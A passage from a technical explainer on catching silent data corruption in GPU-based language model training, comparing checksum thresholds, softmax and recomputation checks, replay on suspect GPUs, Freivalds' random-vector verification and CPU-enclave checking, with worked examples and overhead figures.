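| 1,000 | 100% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

In production, sums of the rounded outputs never led the engineers to a faulty GPU.

The threshold matters even in float32. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* tried a float32 version of the check on its 15 faulty machines, and the check flagged errors frequently on only one. The study set the threshold from the theoretical maximum rounding error, which is much larger than typical noise. On one machine, almost 0.5% of the numbers in one output were wrong, some by a factor of more than 1,000, but the estimated effect was below the threshold. AEGIS instead sets its threshold from recently observed differences. The study gives two other possible reasons for the misses. Some errors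 may have occurred outside matrix multiplication, and the check may have reduced the load on the chips, so that they failed less often.

The theoretical threshold doesn't work for bfloat16. It requires $Ku \le 0.01$, where $K$ is the number of products in each sum and $u$ is the relative size of a rounding step. With $K = 4{,}096$, $Ku$ is about 0.0005 in float32 but 32 in bfloat16.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the noise instead, using about 80 million row sums from a healthy GPU to estimate a threshold that would give one false alarm per million multiplications. With that threshold, the check caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits and 78% in the sign bit, but only 5% in the upper mantissa bits. It caught none of 600 cases with one or four flips in the lowest mantissa bits.

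Operators could easily repeat two of Khosla's mistakes. An early version of the check added all the rows into a single total before comparing, and it missed every flip in a sign or mantissa bit. A later version treated some infinite or undefined differences, the most obvious failures, as healthy because the software's "greater than" test returned false for them.

One false alarm per million may also be too many. If 10,000 GPUs each checked 1,000 multiplications per training step, that rate would produce ten false alarms per step. An operator needs a second, more exact test before removing a GPU.

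### Weights that add up to one

Attention converts queries and keys into weights with a function called softmax, which makes the weights for each word add up to one. AEGIS uses this fact to check attention in the backward pass. Let $P$ be the matrix of weights, with one row per word, and let $dO$ be the gradient that arrives from the next layer. The GPU computes the gradient for the values, the numbers that attention averages, as $dV = P^{T}dO$, where $P^T$ is $P$ with its rows and columns swapped. Since every row of $P$ adds up to one,

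$$\mathbf{1}^{T}dV = (P\mathbf{1})^{T}dO = \mathbf{1}^{T}dO$$

The column sums of the two gradients must therefore match.

Suppose a text has two words, with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8), and the arriving gradients are 5 and 10. Then $dV$ is (5.5, 9.5), which adds up to 15, as do the gradients. If a fault changes the weight 0.3 to 0.4, $dV$ becomes (5.5, 10), which adds up to 15.5, and the check fails. But if a fault changes the first row to (0.6, 0.4), $dV$ becomes (5, 10), which still adds up to 15, so the check passes even though the model has used the wrong weights.

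Lei and colleagues point out that the check also covers earlier computation, since the GPU rebuilds $P$ in the backward pass using totals saved in the forward pass. An error in only one pass would normally make the sum wrong. The check would miss an error that occurs identically in both passes, because the wrong weights would still add up to one. It would also miss queries or keys that were already wrong when attention began. Xia and colleagues found that errors in queries and keys did the most lasting damage in the forward pass, so an operator shouldn't rely on this check alone to catch them.

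### Recomputing on the same GPU

To save memory, training software often discards many intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass. AEGIS uses this recomputation to check for errors with almost no extra computation. It compares a short fingerprint of the original result with one of the recomputed result. If the calculation is deterministic, the two must match exactly, so the check needs no tolerance for rounding and can catch an error even in the last bit. An error early in a chain of operations normally changes the final result, so AEGIS needs to fingerprint only that result.

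The fingerprint combines numbers with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Errors can cancel here too. For example, the XOR of 101 and 011 is 110, and it is still 110 if a fault flips the last bit of both numbers, turning them into 100 and 010. Xia and colleagues add a second fingerprint that mixes in each number's position, which makes such cancellation less likely.

This check found twice as many incidents as the checksums did, partly because it covers operations other than matrix multiplication and attention. AEGIS also applied the checksums to only a sample of operations to save time. Without sampling, all the checks together slowed test runs by at most 2.6%. But the comparison avoids extra computation only where the software already recomputes results, and an operator with enough memory may choose not to recompute them.

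The recomputation runs on the same GPU, so it misses a fault that gives the same wrong answer both times, as the self-cancelling encryption error on Google's core did.

### Replay on the suspect GPU

When the two sums for a row differ by more than the threshold, AEGIS confirms the error by replay:

1. The GPU saves the row of $A$ with the largest discrepancy and the corresponding row of $C$. In most cases $B$ consists of the model's weights, which are still in memory.
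2. When the GPU next has to wait for data from other machines, it computes the row again.
3. AEGIS compares the new row with the saved one, bit for bit.
4. If they differ, AEGIS reports the GPU, and the operator can return to an earlier checkpoint. If they match, AEGIS assumes that the discrepancy was rounding noise.

The last step discards some useful evidence. The two sums come from different calculations, so they can disagree even when a fault repeats exactly. But if the suspect GPU then reproduces its wrong row, AEGIS dismisses the alarm. After a discrepancy exceeds the threshold, AEGIS also raises the threshold temporarily, for example by doubling it. A fault that kept repeating could therefore make the check less sensitive for a while.

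Replay on the same GPU is a reasonable choice for natural faults. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The wrong answers were numbers near zero, large numbers with the wrong sign, or infinity.

Lei and colleagues report that every incident they observed was erratic like this, but that is partly because AEGIS can confirm only faults that behave differently on two attempts. A perfectly consistent fault would not be among the 18. The engineers also repeated whole training tasks and found that the losses agreed. This is some evidence against consistent faults if the repeats assigned the work to different GPUs, but Lei and colleagues don't say whether the repeats did.

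An operator could fix much of this by recomputing the row on another replica, as SDCHunter does with whole training steps. A row of 4,096 numbers in bfloat16 takes only 8 kilobytes. This would still miss a fault shared by both GPUs.

AEGIS has one other safeguard that doesn't depend on the suspect GPU repeating its work. After each step, it compares the size of the discrepancies across replicas and issues a warning if one is vastly larger, for example a million times the level that 90% of replicas stay below. It issued 21 warnings. Eleven came from GPUs that engineers confirmed as faulty, three came early in training, when unusual numbers are common, and Lei and colleagues don't explain one. The other six came from a single GPU over one month, but offline tests could not reproduce its fault. A fault that repeats exactly might look like this, but so might a very rare one.

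Software bugs can also cause mismatches. AEGIS once raised an alarm because a bug in the training software had written data outside its allotted memory.

### Freivalds' random vector

The errors +1 and −1 cancelled because the check always multiplies by a column of ones. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that uses a random column instead. The University of Washington's *CSE525* lecture notes call it one of the first published uses of randomness in algorithms.

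The checker randomly sets each entry of a vector $r$ to 0 or 1, with equal probability, and compares $Cr$ with $A(Br)$. For the faulty product above, $r$ can be any of four vectors. Only the first row can cause a mismatch, because the second row is correct.

| $r$ | First entry of $Cr$ | First entry of $A(Br)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | missed |
| (1, 1) | 41 | 41 | missed |
| (1, 0) | 20 | 19 | caught |
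| (0, 1) | 21 | 22 | caught |

The difference between the two sides is $r_1 - r_2$, which is zero exactly when the coins agree. One trial therefore catches the error with probability one half. Twenty independent trials all miss it with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about once in a million.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows that a similar argument works for every wrong product. Let $E = C - AB$ be the matrix of errors, and suppose the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is not zero. Once all the coins except the one for $r_k$ have been tossed, changing $r_k$ from 0 to 1 changes entry $j$ of $Er$ by $E_{jk}$, so at most one of the two choices can make that entry zero. The check therefore misses the error with probability at most one half, however cleverly someone arranged the errors.

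In practice, random signs (+1 or −1) work better than 0 and 1. They always detect a single wrong entry, and they detect the pair of errors in the example half the time.

An operator also doesn't need to run 20 trials on each product. If a fault corrupts 20 products and the operator checks each one once with a new vector, the chance of missing all 20 is still at most one in a million.

Multiplying two $n$ by $n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ multiplications, and one trial takes about $3n^2$. With $n = 4{,}096$, ten trials should add only 0.7% to the work of computing the product. The actual overhead is higher, because GPUs are less efficient at multiplying by narrow matrices. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured this overhead on NVIDIA's H100 in float32.

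| Matrix size $n$ | Added time for ten trials |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 185% |
| 4,096 | 8.1% |
| 16,384 | 1.06% |
| 32,768 | 0.48% |

In bfloat16, the largest size cost 2.69%, since the multiplication itself is faster.

### Secrecy, trust and tolerance

The proof assumes that the errors don't depend on $r$. If a faulty device can predict the vector, it can produce errors that cancel. Even a random-looking vector doesn't help if it stays the same and becomes known. With (3, 5), for example, the errors +5 and −3 cancel, just as +1 and −1 do with (1, 1). The checker should therefore draw the vector only after the device has delivered its product. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a design that freezes the claimed product, then draws secret vectors inside a protected verifier. However, the check is optional and was off in every configuration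 evaluated in the paper.

The hardware that runs the check must also be trustworthy. A natural fault there would more likely cause a false alarm than let a wrong product pass, but malicious firmware could read the vector or report that the two sides agree.

A different part of the same chip may be independent enough to check for a natural fault. In the GPU with the regular error pattern, the defective execution unit made errors only when it used its matrix circuits. Its vector circuits gave correct results for the same inputs. An operator worried that the chip's designer had planted a fault would want to run the check on another chip, preferably from another company.

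The third limitation is rounding. Training uses rounded arithmetic, so the checker has to accept small differences. In *Kernel Contracts*, the check never found a single entry that was off by half the tolerance and always found one that was off by 1.5 times the tolerance. More random vectors would not reveal errors that are too small. The check can be much stronger in exact arithmetic. *Maverick* (2026) uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime, so one random vector misses a wrong product with probability at most one divided by that prime. With a prime near 2<sup>61</sup>, that would be less than one in two quintillion.

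Real errors may often be small. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, flipped bits in the running sums inside a GPU's multiplication and found that the errors were often only 2 to 9% of a typical entry. Their method uses random signs to detect and locate wrong entries. It recovered 55% of these faults when they set it up for errors as large as a typical entry, and all of them when they set it up for the smaller errors. The method also confirms errors by recomputing on the same device, and they say it doesn't cover a permanent fault that corrupts both results identically.

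### Checking a GPU from outside

Several recent systems treat the GPU as untrusted and check it from a CPU enclave, a protected part of the processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to training. It addresses the case of a company that promises to add noise to its gradients to protect people's data but cheats to get a better model. The GPU computes the gradients, and the enclave adds the noise, updates the model and recomputes a random sample of the GPU's work.

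This slowed language model training by 4.4 to 14.9%, whereas training entirely inside the enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The method reliably catches frequent cheating. In the attacks Ge and colleagues tried, cheating in fewer than 50 steps brought little or no benefit, but a saboteur with a different aim might need fewer steps.

Ge and colleagues also account for the fact that a GPU that deliberately returns wrong results can hide small changes within the tolerance. Their system adds up the discrepancies it tolerates in the steps it checks and limits the total. AEGIS could do the same with its sums. A fault whose errors were individually too small to raise an alarm might still push the total over the limit, although ordinary rounding would add to the total too.

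*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks attention in finished models rather than during training. With a prompt of 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the system produced the first token of its answer 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than when the whole model ran in the enclave. Much of the design is meant to reduce data transfer between the GPU and the CPU.

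Built-in checks on the same chip don't have this problem, but their overhead is not always lower. *V-ABFT* (2026) reports an average overhead of 11.98% for checksums built into matrix multiplication on Huawei's Ascend chips.

An outside check on a large training run would also spend most of its time moving data. To have one product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices checked, a GPU would have to send the two inputs in bfloat16 and the product in float32, about 134 megabytes in total. Sending that much at 50 gigabytes a second takes 2.7 milliseconds, while a GPU that performs 500 trillion operations a second does the multiplication in 0.27 milliseconds, so checking every product this way would be too slow to be practical.

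Checking one product in 1,000, chosen at random after the GPU has finished it, would add about 1% to the multiplication time, even if the GPU had to wait for each transfer. If the CPU used 20 random vectors for each check, a fault that corrupted 10,000 products by more than the tolerance would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of going undetected. This would hold even if every GPU in the cluster had the fault, because the CPU would not depend on another GPU for the right answer.
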